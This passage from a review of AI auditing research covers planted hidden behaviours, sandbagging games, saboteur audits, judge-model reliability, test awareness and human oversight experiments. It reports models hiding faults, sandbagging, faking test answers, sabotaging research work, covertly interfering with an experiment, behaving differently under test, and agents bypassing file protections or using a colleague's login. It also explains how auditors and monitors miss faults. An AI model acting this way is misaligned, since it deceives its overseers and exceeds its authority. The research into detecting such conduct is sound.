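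Another target was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. The auditing agent found this in one of 16 runs using plain chat. It found it in eight when it also had a sparse autoencoder, because features about regulation and criticism of government gave it a subject to ask about. With an activation oracle, a second model that describes the target's internal activity in words, it succeeded in 14 runs. With a helper, it succeeded in 15 runs using text completion and 15 using prefilling, without any view of the target's internals.

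### How the training method changed the results

To plant each behaviour, the researchers trained half the models on conversations in which an assistant displayed it and the other half on documents describing it, written as fictional reports on tests of the model. They then trained all 56 models not to admit the behaviour, using a weaker form of this training for half of each group and a stronger form for the other half.

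Models trained on documents were much easier to audit than models trained on conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues report that, before the training against admissions, the document-trained models revealed their behaviour in about 51% of answers to test prompts, compared with 9% for the conversation-trained models. The stronger form of that training cut both figures to 2% or less, but a large difference remained in the audits. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group (documents, weaker concealment) and 22.2% on the hardest (conversations, stronger concealment).

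The gap is even wider for the best tool, text completion with a helper. It found 86.6% and 82.6% of the behaviours in the two groups of models trained on documents. Its overall score was 58.0% and all four groups are the same size, so it averaged only about 31% on the models trained on conversations. This is probably because text completion asks the target to continue a document, and the easier models were trained on documents. On the hardest group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

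Tools that require access to the model's internals followed the same pattern. The five tools averaged 46.9% in the easiest group, compared with 40.2% for plain chat, but fell three to four points below plain chat against the stronger concealment. These results support white-box access less than one would expect from Casper and colleagues' argument, at least when an AI agent has to use the tools.

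The 58% is therefore an average over a mix of models that the researchers chose. Testing only the hardest group would have made the tools look nearly worthless, while testing only the easiest would have made auditing look close to solved. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which group's faults best resemble those of future frontier models.

### Why good tools did not always help

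Some tools revealed clear evidence of a behaviour when the researchers tested them alone, but did little to raise the agent's success rate. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and trace it to several of the agent's habits.

In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. With the plain version, the agent found only about 15% of the document-trained behaviours that the helper version reliably exposed. When it could set the opening words of the target's answer, it often chose words that the target would probably have written anyway.

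Tools also misled the agent. Petri's standard scenarios mostly give the target a chance to commit serious sabotage, which few AuditBench models were trained to do. After reading the summaries, the agent questioned the target about a third as often as it did with plain chat, and in half of those runs it tested ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. Petri did help with one behaviour that shows up over several turns. The agent detected a target's deference to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But it detected a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Honesty steering did more harm because it made targets admit to faults they did not have.

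The agent sometimes failed to reach the right conclusion even with good evidence. One target faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The autoencoder listed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. Another target became wildly enthusiastic as conversations went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

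Anyone who buys or builds an auditing tool should therefore test it with the auditor who will use it. Part of the gap may exist because the agent ran on a modest model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to depend less on helpers. If so, a current agent could do better with the same tools than the AuditBench scores suggest.

### Later tools tested on the same models

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) presents an improved form of honesty steering. The agent found 83–91% of the behaviours in the document-trained models with the improved tool, 35–39% with the original tool and 42–44% without steering. Steering's poor result in AuditBench was therefore due more to that version of the tool than to steering itself. But the new test covered only the easier half of the benchmark, where text completion with a helper had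 already exceeded 80%.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to make the target describe its own faults. They used hundreds of models with known behaviours, all derived from the same original, to train a small add-on that makes each model describe what it has learned. An auditor can then attach the add-on to a new model from the same family. On AuditBench, the agent succeeded in 59% of runs with this tool, against 53% with the next best tool in their comparison. AuditBench's own figure for its best tool is 58.0%, so the real lead may be only one percentage point.

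Tests on other models show more clearly what the add-on can do. On a copy of the hidden-objective model, 100 questions brought out 16 of the 52 trained behaviours with the add-on and two without it. But the model never stated that it was trying to get high scores from a reward model, so an auditor would have learned about some of the behaviours but not the objective behind them. Shenoy and colleagues also tested nine models that comply with harmful requests if the user writes them in code. The add-on identified the fault in 57.8% of attempts, and at least once in seven of the models.

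The add-on works best on behaviours that a model acquired after it diverged from the common original. When Shenoy and colleagues put a behaviour into the original, the share of answers that revealed it fell from 22–26% to 8–10%. A company that adapts someone else's model could use the method to check its own changes, but it would learn less about faults that came with the model.

### Models that underperform on purpose

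A model that sandbags, or deliberately does badly on tests of dangerous abilities, could lead its developer to release it with too few safeguards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a game at the UK AI Security Institute in which the blue team received five models, two of which were sandbagging. Some of the models, including sound ones, had harmless habits that might arouse suspicion, such as overusing double negatives.

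The blue team of three or four people first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, question the models and apply probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It judged only one of the five models correctly, fewer than the two or three expected from random guessing. It put the chance of sandbagging above 90% for all three models that were not sandbagging. Cedar, the only model it considered fit for release, was sandbagging on many of the tests.

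Even the team's correct verdict, on a model called Oak, was based partly on a mistake. The team was most suspicious of Oak's results on a reasoning test, where Oak was performing normally. They were less sure about the hacking exercise, the only test on which Oak was underperforming.

The blue team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further. A sandbagging model should improve sharply after training on a single correct answer, because it already has the ability. The training exposed Cedar and cleared one of the sound models. But the team's estimate for Oak fell from 93% to 49%, so it no longer had a correct verdict on Oak and finished with two correct verdicts out of five. It had run out of time to try the training on the hacking exercise. Taylor and colleagues later found that doing so would probably have exposed Oak.

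Such training is better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. It restored full performance in both sandbagging models, but it also improved some models that were not sandbagging, so an improvement is only weak evidence of sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers apply it before testing for dangerous abilities, whether or not they suspect sandbagging. They stress that a single blue team and a handful of models are too few to estimate a detection rate.

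Shenoy and colleagues' add-on gave a weak signal on the same two sandbagging models. It produced claims of sandbagging-like behaviour in 33.0% of answers, compared with 15.8% for similar models with other faults. An auditor who initially thought sandbagging and another fault equally likely would be only about 68% sure of sandbagging after one such answer. The answers also did not describe what the two models actually did.

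### A trial of Anthropic's audit before release

The games so far tested tools and teams assembled for research, whereas *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic carries out before releasing a model. The red team prepared two sound models and three that sabotaged Anthropic's internal work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. It did not train those three to hide the sabotage from auditors.

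Anthropic's version of Petri generated about 2,100 test transcripts from about 700 scenario instructions. Samuel Bowman, who has the same role in the real audits, then had two hours to study the results. He correctly identified which of the five models were saboteurs and which were sound. Tossing a coin for each model would get all five right about 3% of the time. He put the chance that a model was a saboteur above 97% for each actual saboteur and below 50% for each sound model.

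The agent alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It nearly always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but it left the incriminating examples for the other two out of its final report. Those two models' average scores did not stand out either, because even the sound models in the game behaved erratically. Bowman found the evidence by opening the transcripts with the highest scores. According to Treutlein and colleagues, the agent would have succeeded by itself if the saboteurs had been compared with a released Claude model, which behaves better.

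This is the best result in any of these games, but it is also the easiest case. Treutlein and colleagues expect much more trouble with a model whose sabotage looks like honest mistakes. An auditor would then have to compare average performance over many tasks, and Treutlein and colleagues have not seen their agents do this effectively.

### Scoring, false alarms and natural faults

AuditBench's scoring makes auditors look more accurate than they are. A run counts as a success if any of the ten guesses is right, so a successful report may contain nine false accusations, and a developer who received it would have to investigate all ten guesses. However, some of the "wrong" guesses may describe real oddities of the original Llama model, for which the agent gets no credit. Because every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, the benchmark can't measure how often auditors raise false alarms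 about sound models. In the sandbagging game, three of the blue team's four initial errors were false alarms.

Faults may also be far more common in these games than in practice. The human auditors in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) knew that half of the experiments they might examine contained sabotage. Suppose an auditor catches 80% of faulty systems and wrongly flags 20% of sound ones. If half of all systems are faulty, 80% of the flags will be correct, but if one in a hundred is faulty, only about 4% will be.

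It is unclear whether natural faults would be easier or harder to find than planted ones. Red teams usually add a behaviour through a short period of extra training. Sheshadri and colleagues note that this changes a small, recognisable part of the model, which may make the fault easier to detect than one that developed gradually. Taylor and colleagues give a reason planted faults may be harder to find. A model trained directly to underperform can do so without reasoning about it, which leaves no sign of a plan in its written reasoning for an auditor to find.

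Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tested one method on both kinds of fault. They began with five models that misbehaved only when their instructions suggested that nobody would review the answers, and paired each with a counterpart that did not have the fault. Ten prompting attacks brought out the bad behaviour equally often in the faulty models and their counterparts. The researchers then trained a small share of each model's parameters, typically 3–10%, on examples that openly showed the suspected behaviour. They could identify the faulty model in each pair because it learned the behaviour faster.

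Kane and colleagues also examined a natural fault in a version of Alibaba's Qwen model. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that made the model claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When the researchers trained 5% of the parameters they could adjust, the false claims about code reached 64% of the level that full training produced, while the other two behaviours stayed at zero.

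This method requires examples of the behaviour, so an auditor can use it to confirm a suspicion but not to form one. It also does not reveal the circumstances in which the behaviour appears. Kane and colleagues have not measured how often it misses a fault or raises a false alarm.

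## Whether AI judges are reliable and whether models behave normally under test

Outside auditing games, an auditor's report can't be checked against a deliberately planted fault. An automated audit is then informative only if the judge model scores the transcripts correctly and the target model behaves as it would with real users. Researchers have found problems with both conditions.

### How Petri runs an audit

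Anthropic released Petri, the automated auditor that featured in AuditBench and the saboteur trial, as free software in October 2025. An audit starts from a seed instruction, a short, plain-language description of what to test. For the refund agent, a researcher might write, "Find out whether the agent invents a policy to avoid paying a customer with a good claim."

An auditor model turns the seed into a plan and a setting. It writes the target's standing instructions, plays the customer and invents tools, such as an order database. When the target looks up an order, the auditor writes the result a real database would have returned. The auditor can also supply the first words of the target's answer, or return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else.

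The judge model then reads the finished transcript and scores it from 0 to 1 on several counts, such as deception and flattery. Petri runs many seeds in parallel and gives people the most worrying transcripts to read. The outcome of the saboteur trial depended on this human reading.

Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 models with 111 seeds. The audits drew out deception, attempts to subvert oversight and help with harmful requests. Average scores for misaligned behaviour ranged from about 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 to about 0.44 for the worst models. Anthropic's own model did best by a slight margin, but Anthropic conceded that the comparison was complicated because Sonnet 4.5 often speculated about whether it was being tested. The scores also depend on the share of seeds that give a model a chance to misbehave, which Anthropic later called largely arbitrary, so they are not failure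 rates.

The individual transcripts were often more informative than the averages. In one set of scenarios, the auditor placed models in fictional companies and buried evidence of wrongdoing in the companies' files. Some models tried to report the company to outsiders even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. The researchers then changed one feature of the scenario at a time. Attempts to report generally fell most when the instructions no longer gave the model freedom to act on its own.

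Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds and took steps to make the tests more realistic. Two auditor models from different companies ran all 181 seeds on each target, and three judges from three companies scored every transcript, giving 1,086 scores per target. Petri 3.0, released in May 2026, let users change the auditor and target components separately and connected to Bloom, a tool that measures one chosen behaviour in depth. An add-on called Dish runs the target with the instructions and surrounding software of a real product. Anthropic also handed Petri's development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs so that people would see its results as neutral. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the current version as a collaboration with the UK AI Security Institute.

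*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that used Petri to simulate an AI laboratory in which the model had objected to an experiment on welfare grounds. Each of 12 models went through the scenario 20 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs and hid it in 11. Ten of the other 11 models never interfered covertly.

Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these rates. They refined the scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so another model may look better only because nobody searched as hard for its weak points. Twenty runs is also a small sample. By the calculation behind the rule of three, a model with 20 clean runs could still covertly sabotage the experiment up to about 14% of the time in this scenario.

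### How often judges agree with people

*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in AI models, reports that its judge model agreed with human labellers nearly as often as they agreed with each other. Six people labelled 90 answers, with two people labelling each answer. The judge agreed with them in 86.7% of comparisons, and they agreed with each other in 88.9%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.71 for the judge and 0.76 for the people.

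People and AI judges agree less often on matters of opinion. In *ATOD* (2026), which tests assistants that carry out tasks for users, a researcher checked 2,880 decisions by a judge model and agreed with 94.0% of them, but with only 81.6% of those about whether an assistant was helpful when it took the initiative. Much of what Petri scores, such as flattery, requires this kind of judgement.

Two AI judges may also agree with each other without being right. *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models respect the norms of honest research, used two AI judges that agreed on 96.3% of more than 20,000 answers. Pairs of people who labelled a sample of those answers agreed 90.5–93.2% of the time. The judges and the people agreed least on prompts classed as covert, and the people also disagreed most with each other on these.

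When faults are rare, an AI judge's overall agreement with people is a poor measure of how well it finds them. Suppose 50 of 1,000 transcripts contain a fault, and a judge finds 25 of them with no false alarms. It would classify 97.5% of the transcripts correctly while missing half the faults. An audit report should therefore state how many known faults the judge missed, as well as how often it agreed with people.

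Some judges tend to miss faults. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of how models handle human rights, the judges Grok, Gemini and Fanar all missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable answers. Fanar missed 14 to 20 violations for every false alarm, or about five when its instructions included worked examples. Another judge erred in the opposite direction. One judge's safety filter also blocked it from scoring some answers, disproportionately those that contained violations, so scores were missing where an auditor would need them most. Auditor models can cause a similar gap. Song and Qi (2026) argue in *ANCHOR* that an auditor that refuses to play a malicious user makes the target look safer than it is.

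### Judges that favour similar models

A judge without an answer key has to rely on its own answer to each question. If the judge and the target make the same mistake, the judge will mark the target's wrong answer as correct. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves for this reason, especially models from the same company. They underrated more accurate models, because they marked right answers as wrong when their own answers were mistaken.

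*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) showed that the bias extends beyond a judge's own family. They had nine judges mark 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions, and measured how much more each model's mistakes overlapped with the judge's than their accuracies would produce by chance. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version marked with an answer key, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

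All nine judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own. After controlling for the models' actual accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges. Goel and colleagues note that this doesn't prove similarity causes the higher scores, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without also changing its abilities.

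Models also judge an action more leniently when it appears to be their own. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) compares judgements of the same action with and without signs that the judge itself had taken it, and finds the largest effect for incorrect code and harmful actions on a computer. If a company asks an agent to check its own steps, the agent may do worse than it does when judging other models' transcripts.

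Petri 2.0 uses judges from three companies, which is a sensible response to favouritism but does not help if all the judges make the same mistake.

### Why a second judge may add little

Suppose two judges each miss 10% of faults, and a person reads every transcript that either flags. If their misses are independent, both miss a fault 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so together they catch 99%. If their misses have correlation *ρ*, the formula Ghanem and Al-Bander use gives a joint miss rate of 0.01 + 0.09*ρ*.

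| Correlation between the judges' misses | Faults both miss, per 1,000 | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10 | 99% |
| 0.26 | 33 | 96.7% |
| 0.39 | 45 | 95.5% |
| 1 (always miss the same faults) | 100 | 90% |

The two middle values come from experiments, though on simpler tasks than judging transcripts. The 0.39 is an average correlation from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), in which nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. At that correlation, two judges would miss 4.5 times as many faults as two independent judges.

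Kohli converts the correlation into a number of effective votes, *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) for *k* judges with average correlation *ρ*. The nine judges amount to about 2.2 effective votes, and adding more judges of the same kind could never raise that number above 1/*ρ*, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%.

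Some of these errors are debatable, because Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included many items that people disagree on. But the panel was worth only 2.0 votes on another task, choosing the better of two answers.

More capable models tend to share more errors. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, Kim, Garg and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. The overlap was greater among more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues found the same trend in 130 models. These models are now old, but in the newer tests in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong still picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

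The Colombian test also shows that a majority vote can discard correct answers. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. An auditor can avoid this by having a person read every transcript that at least one judge flags, but this produces more false alarms. If two judges each wrongly flag 5% of sound transcripts, a person will have to read between 5% and 10% of the sound transcripts unnecessarily.

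Choosing judges from different model families does little to reduce the errors they share. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested 15 open-weight models, using probes of each model's internal activity to detect whether it accepted a claim. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Across individual pairs, this share ranged from 0.5% to 29%, largely because some models were more accurate than others. An auditor would therefore do better to choose judges by accuracy than by family.

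Gorbett and colleagues also show how to detect some shared errors without an answer key. The auditor asks both judges about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both judges accept both statements, they share an error. In the models' written answers, this exposed 30–78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset and models. The method misses cases in which both judges consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one. To find those, the auditor has to check the judges against cases with known answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues recommend doing this for every pairing of judge and target.

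### Models that recognise a test

Even a perfect judge can only score what the target does during the test. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 study by the research programme MATS and Apollo Research that used 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets. Leading models were nearly as good as people at telling tests from real use, though they overestimated how often they were being tested. Later that year, Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had interrupted by saying "I think you're testing me" during a clumsy test of political flattery.

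There is some evidence that this recognition changes behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which researchers edited a model's written reasoning. The model took more covert actions when they removed passages about being tested, and fewer when they inserted such passages. Good behaviour in a test may therefore overstate how well a model will behave in use.

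But models that recognise a test don't always behave better. In Lynch and colleagues' scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. It covertly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, too few runs to show whether suspecting a test affected its behaviour. Models can also mistake something real for part of a test. According to *Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?*, Claude agents attacked real targets during hacking tests, sometimes apparently taking the people involved for simulations.

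Petri 2.0 includes two changes meant to make its tests harder to recognise. A separate AI model checks each message before the auditor sends it, and returns it for rewriting if it seems implausible. Anthropic also rewrote the seeds to include specific names and places, and to introduce temptations later and less obviously. Together, the changes cut the rate at which Claude models remarked on being tested by a median of 47.3%. The message filter alone cut it by 37.2%, and the new seeds alone by 21.7%.

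Some clues have to stay because they are part of what the test measures. For example, an auditor can only learn how a model uses unusual authority by giving it some. The changes also made some temptations so subtle that the target models missed them. As a result, several models took unrequested drastic actions less often, but this does not show that they would resist a temptation they noticed. Anthropic could count only the suspicions that models put into words. The UK AI Security Institute has built on Petri to create its own, more realistic simulation of a coding agent inside an AI company.

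### Models that respond to who is asking

A model may also behave differently depending on who appears to be using it. In an August 2026 study with Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude the same tasks under 280 user identities. A quarter of the identities were prominent people in AI, and another quarter were invented people with the same employers. The rest were celebrities from other fields and invented ordinary Americans. Claude saw each user's email address and a short profile, as it might in Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code.

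The average effects were small. With prominent AI figures, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident than with ordinary users that it would act as it had just said, and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve hard problems. It also graded other answers 0.11 points lower out of ten, and it produced written reasoning 4 percentage points more often in the task about its own actions. The invented colleagues had weaker effects in the same direction, so Claude was responding to the names as well as the employers.

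A few people had much larger effects. Claude's confidence in its own future actions fell by 5 points with Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic. That is almost eight standard deviations from the typical result for ordinary users. When a borderline harmful request appeared to come from her, Claude was 7.3 points less likely to question her motives and 8.1 points more likely to give substantial help. It was 14 points more likely to show suspicion with the linguist Emily Bender. The study found no sign that anyone had sought special treatment, and on average Claude refused prominent AI figures about as often as other users.

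Zhong and colleagues repeated two of the tasks on 24 models from six families, comparing Askell with ordinary users. With her name, 22 of the models were less confident, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. Older models often mentioned the user's identity in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 30% of cases, but the latest Claude and GPT models did so in under 3%, even though their behaviour still changed. This weakens any audit that infers a model hasn't noticed a test because it doesn't mention one.

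The study mostly measured answers to fixed questions, and a model may not act as it predicts it will. In a pilot, identity made no detectable difference when a Claude model judged whether transcripts contained a specific kind of cheating, which is reassuring about AI judges that are asked clear factual questions. Still, an auditor who logs in with a safety institute's email address, or fills a test with invented companies, may see different behaviour than other users do. Auditors can check for this by repeating some tests under ordinary identities.

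### Continuation audits

An auditor model that has to invent a whole workplace will often get details wrong. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) instead started with 100 real coding sessions from a public collection and had an AI model choose where to cut each one. An auditor model then read the session up to the cut and continued it for at most three exchanges, writing the user's messages and the tools' results. The judge scored only what the target did after the cut.

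To test realism, Lim and Neo showed a judge model pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from an untouched session, and asked which was more realistic. The judge chose audits that continued a real session 42% of the time. When the original sessions were used in place of those audits, it chose them 43% of the time, so continuing the sessions barely reduced their realism. It chose audits that Petri built from scratch only 29% of the time. The result for continuations is based on just ten source sessions. Target models wrote that they might be in a test in five of the 900 audits and one of the 100 real sessions.

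The audits tested whether agents were overeager, meaning that they went beyond what the user had authorised. Each of the three models (Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro) faced three situations.

| Situation | What counted as overreach | Rate across the three models |
|---|---|---|
| The user only asks questions | Changing files | 6–31% |
| The agent's login fails, and a colleague's is nearby | Using the colleague's login | 1–6% |
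| A file the agent needs to edit is read-only | Getting around the protection | 87–94% |

The last row is less alarming than it looks, because an agent could reasonably take a read-only setting for a glitch. Lim and Neo therefore repeated the audits with a written rule against editing protected files. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro then never got around the protection, but Kimi K3 still did in 13 of 100 audits. That result is much stronger evidence of a fault, because Kimi K3 disobeyed an explicit instruction.

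The judges' figures also depend on definitions. A person who checked 30 of the audits agreed with the judges for the login and the read-only file in every case that could be decided, but with the judge for the questions in only seven of ten. All three disagreements concerned edits to comments or documents, which the written definition counted as overreach and the person did not. By the person's standard, only about 55% of that judge's flags were correct.

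The method has other weaknesses. In some audits, the agent never came across the colleague's login, so the low rate in that row partly reflects a lack of opportunity. The same DeepSeek model was both auditor and judge, and one of the targets was also a DeepSeek model. Claude wrote the first part of every session, but none of the targets was a Claude model, so a target might have noticed that the earlier work was not its own. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.5, when asked, spotted inserted text that went against its preferences in 9–35% of cases, with no false alarms. Models also often drifted back to their usual behaviour without mentioning that the text was not theirs, and Lim and Neo's scan for remarks about testing would not catch this.

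### Tests or samples of ordinary use

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks auditors cannot rely on test environments alone. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026), that they also need to sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and co-wrote its study, objected that reading random interactions does not help auditors anticipate new problems.

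Real cases and staged tests support different claims. Auditors can use a sample of real cases to estimate how often a retailer's refund agent fails customers, and there is no staged test for the agent to recognise. But the sample contains only situations that have already come up. If the retailer plans to let the agent issue store credit next month, only a test can show beforehand how it might misuse that power. Tests also let auditors change one feature at a time to find out what triggers a behaviour, as Anthropic did with its whistleblowing scenarios.

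Sampling also requires access to records. Lim and Neo note that OpenAI and Anthropic found recent cases of overreach by running monitors on their own internal traffic, which independent researchers cannot use. They add that many open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have no such monitoring. Auditors can therefore use Chiodo's approach only if the operator gives them access.

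## Experiments on human reviewers and on auditors' pay

The operator's staff already have the records that outside auditors have to ask for, and lawmakers rely on these staff to catch mistakes. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of AI systems to protect people's fundamental rights. Several experiments have tested how well people review an AI system's advice. Outside auditors have a different weakness, because the company they audit often chooses and pays them. The most relevant trial of this problem took place among factories in India and did not involve AI.

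### Following advice too readily, or not enough

Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it, is one possible reason for the two-second refund approvals in the retailer's log. Researchers have also documented the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in which people disregard a machine's advice even when it is good.

A reviewer who overcomes one of these tendencies may fall into the other. Suppose the refund agent decides 100 claims and gets five wrong. A suspicious manager corrects four of the five but also reverses 5% of the 95 right decisions, which adds nearly five new mistakes. The final decisions are slightly worse than the agent's own, but counting only the mistakes the manager caught would not show this.

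### Risk scores and the first experiments

Much of the early research concerned risk scores, such as those that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Green and Chen, in *Disparate Interactions*, pointed out that judges make the final decision, so testing a score on its own doesn't show how it affects defendants. Their experiment found a bias that an audit of the score alone would have missed. Participants who saw the score and then made their own predictions were 36.4% more likely to raise the risk above the score when the defendant was black than when the defendant was white, and 21.5% less likely to lower it.

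*Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, covers this work and similar experiments on lending. It reports that seeing risk scores also made participants more averse to risk. Green and Chen (2020) explain in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* that this matters because a decision about releasing a defendant has to balance risk against other goals, so a score can improve people's predictions and still lead them to worse decisions. These were controlled experiments, but judges may behave differently at work.

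In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 standard deviations. The loss was concentrated in tasks where people chose between fixed options, such as approving or refusing a refund.

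The results varied widely, and the best predictor was whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination beat them by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI did better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for both.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with the AI's advice |
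|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% correct | 69% correct |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% correct | 81% correct | 90% correct |

People's changes to the AI's answers led to a net loss of four correct answers per hundred with the hotel reviews and a net gain of 17 per hundred with the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust their own judgement over the AI's, though their analysis does not test this explanation directly.

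The averages don't show how often reviewers catch rare, serious faults, which matters more for oversight than overall accuracy. The AI systems in these experiments are also old. As systems improve, reviewers will likely be more often in the position of the people judging hotel reviews.

### A discriminatory AI and 1,411 professionals

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human reviewers stop an AI system from discriminating. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants for jobs and loans. The applicants did sums for five minutes to simulate job performance. They also received a loan to invest and chose how much of the proceeds to return to the lender.

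The researchers used these results to train AI models that predicted which applicants would do well. A "fair" version used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

The reviewers were 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking. Each picked one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third worked without AI, a third saw grades from the fair AI, and a third saw grades from the generic AI. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the generic AI could lead them to discriminate.

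Despite the warning, reviewers followed the generic AI as readily as other reviewers followed the fair one. Reviewers without AI tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, the bias towards women disappeared, but the nationality bias did not shrink. With the generic AI, reviewers discriminated against women and Italians.

Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, the reviewers picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore see algorithm aversion here, not automation bias. The generic AI's discrimination still affected the outcome, because a small influence on each decision adds up over the group's roughly 5,700 choices. An operator therefore can't show that oversight works just by showing that staff often overrule the system.

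The reviewers also had little reason to prevent discrimination. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant performed, and most would have earned more by always following the AI, whichever version they had. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said that when making such decisions at work, they put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness. They wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. The experiment therefore tested oversight as an extra duty in a job with other goals. The retailer's manager is probably in the same position.

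Kaya and Bogers (2026) write that few studies compare the fairness of hiring decisions made by people, by AI and by the two together.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

Green (2021) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments, and argues that such policies can do harm. People are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, but putting a person formally in charge makes it easier for an agency to justify using a faulty or controversial system. If something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the system can avoid responsibility by blaming the reviewer. The retailer could similarly describe every refund decision as a manager's, even if no manager had time to read the cases.

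Green would make institutions responsible instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all, produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and then get approval through a democratic public review. Walter (2023) similarly proposes that, under the AI Act, authorities should test human oversight and stop relying on it where it fails to prevent harm.

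Defenders of human oversight reply that reviewers fail because they lack training, time or the authority to overrule the system. They can point to some successes, such as the drivers who took over from self-driving cars in danger and the child-welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's bad advice, both mentioned in The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*. Overseers do often have many cases to get through on a tight schedule, according to Green in Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

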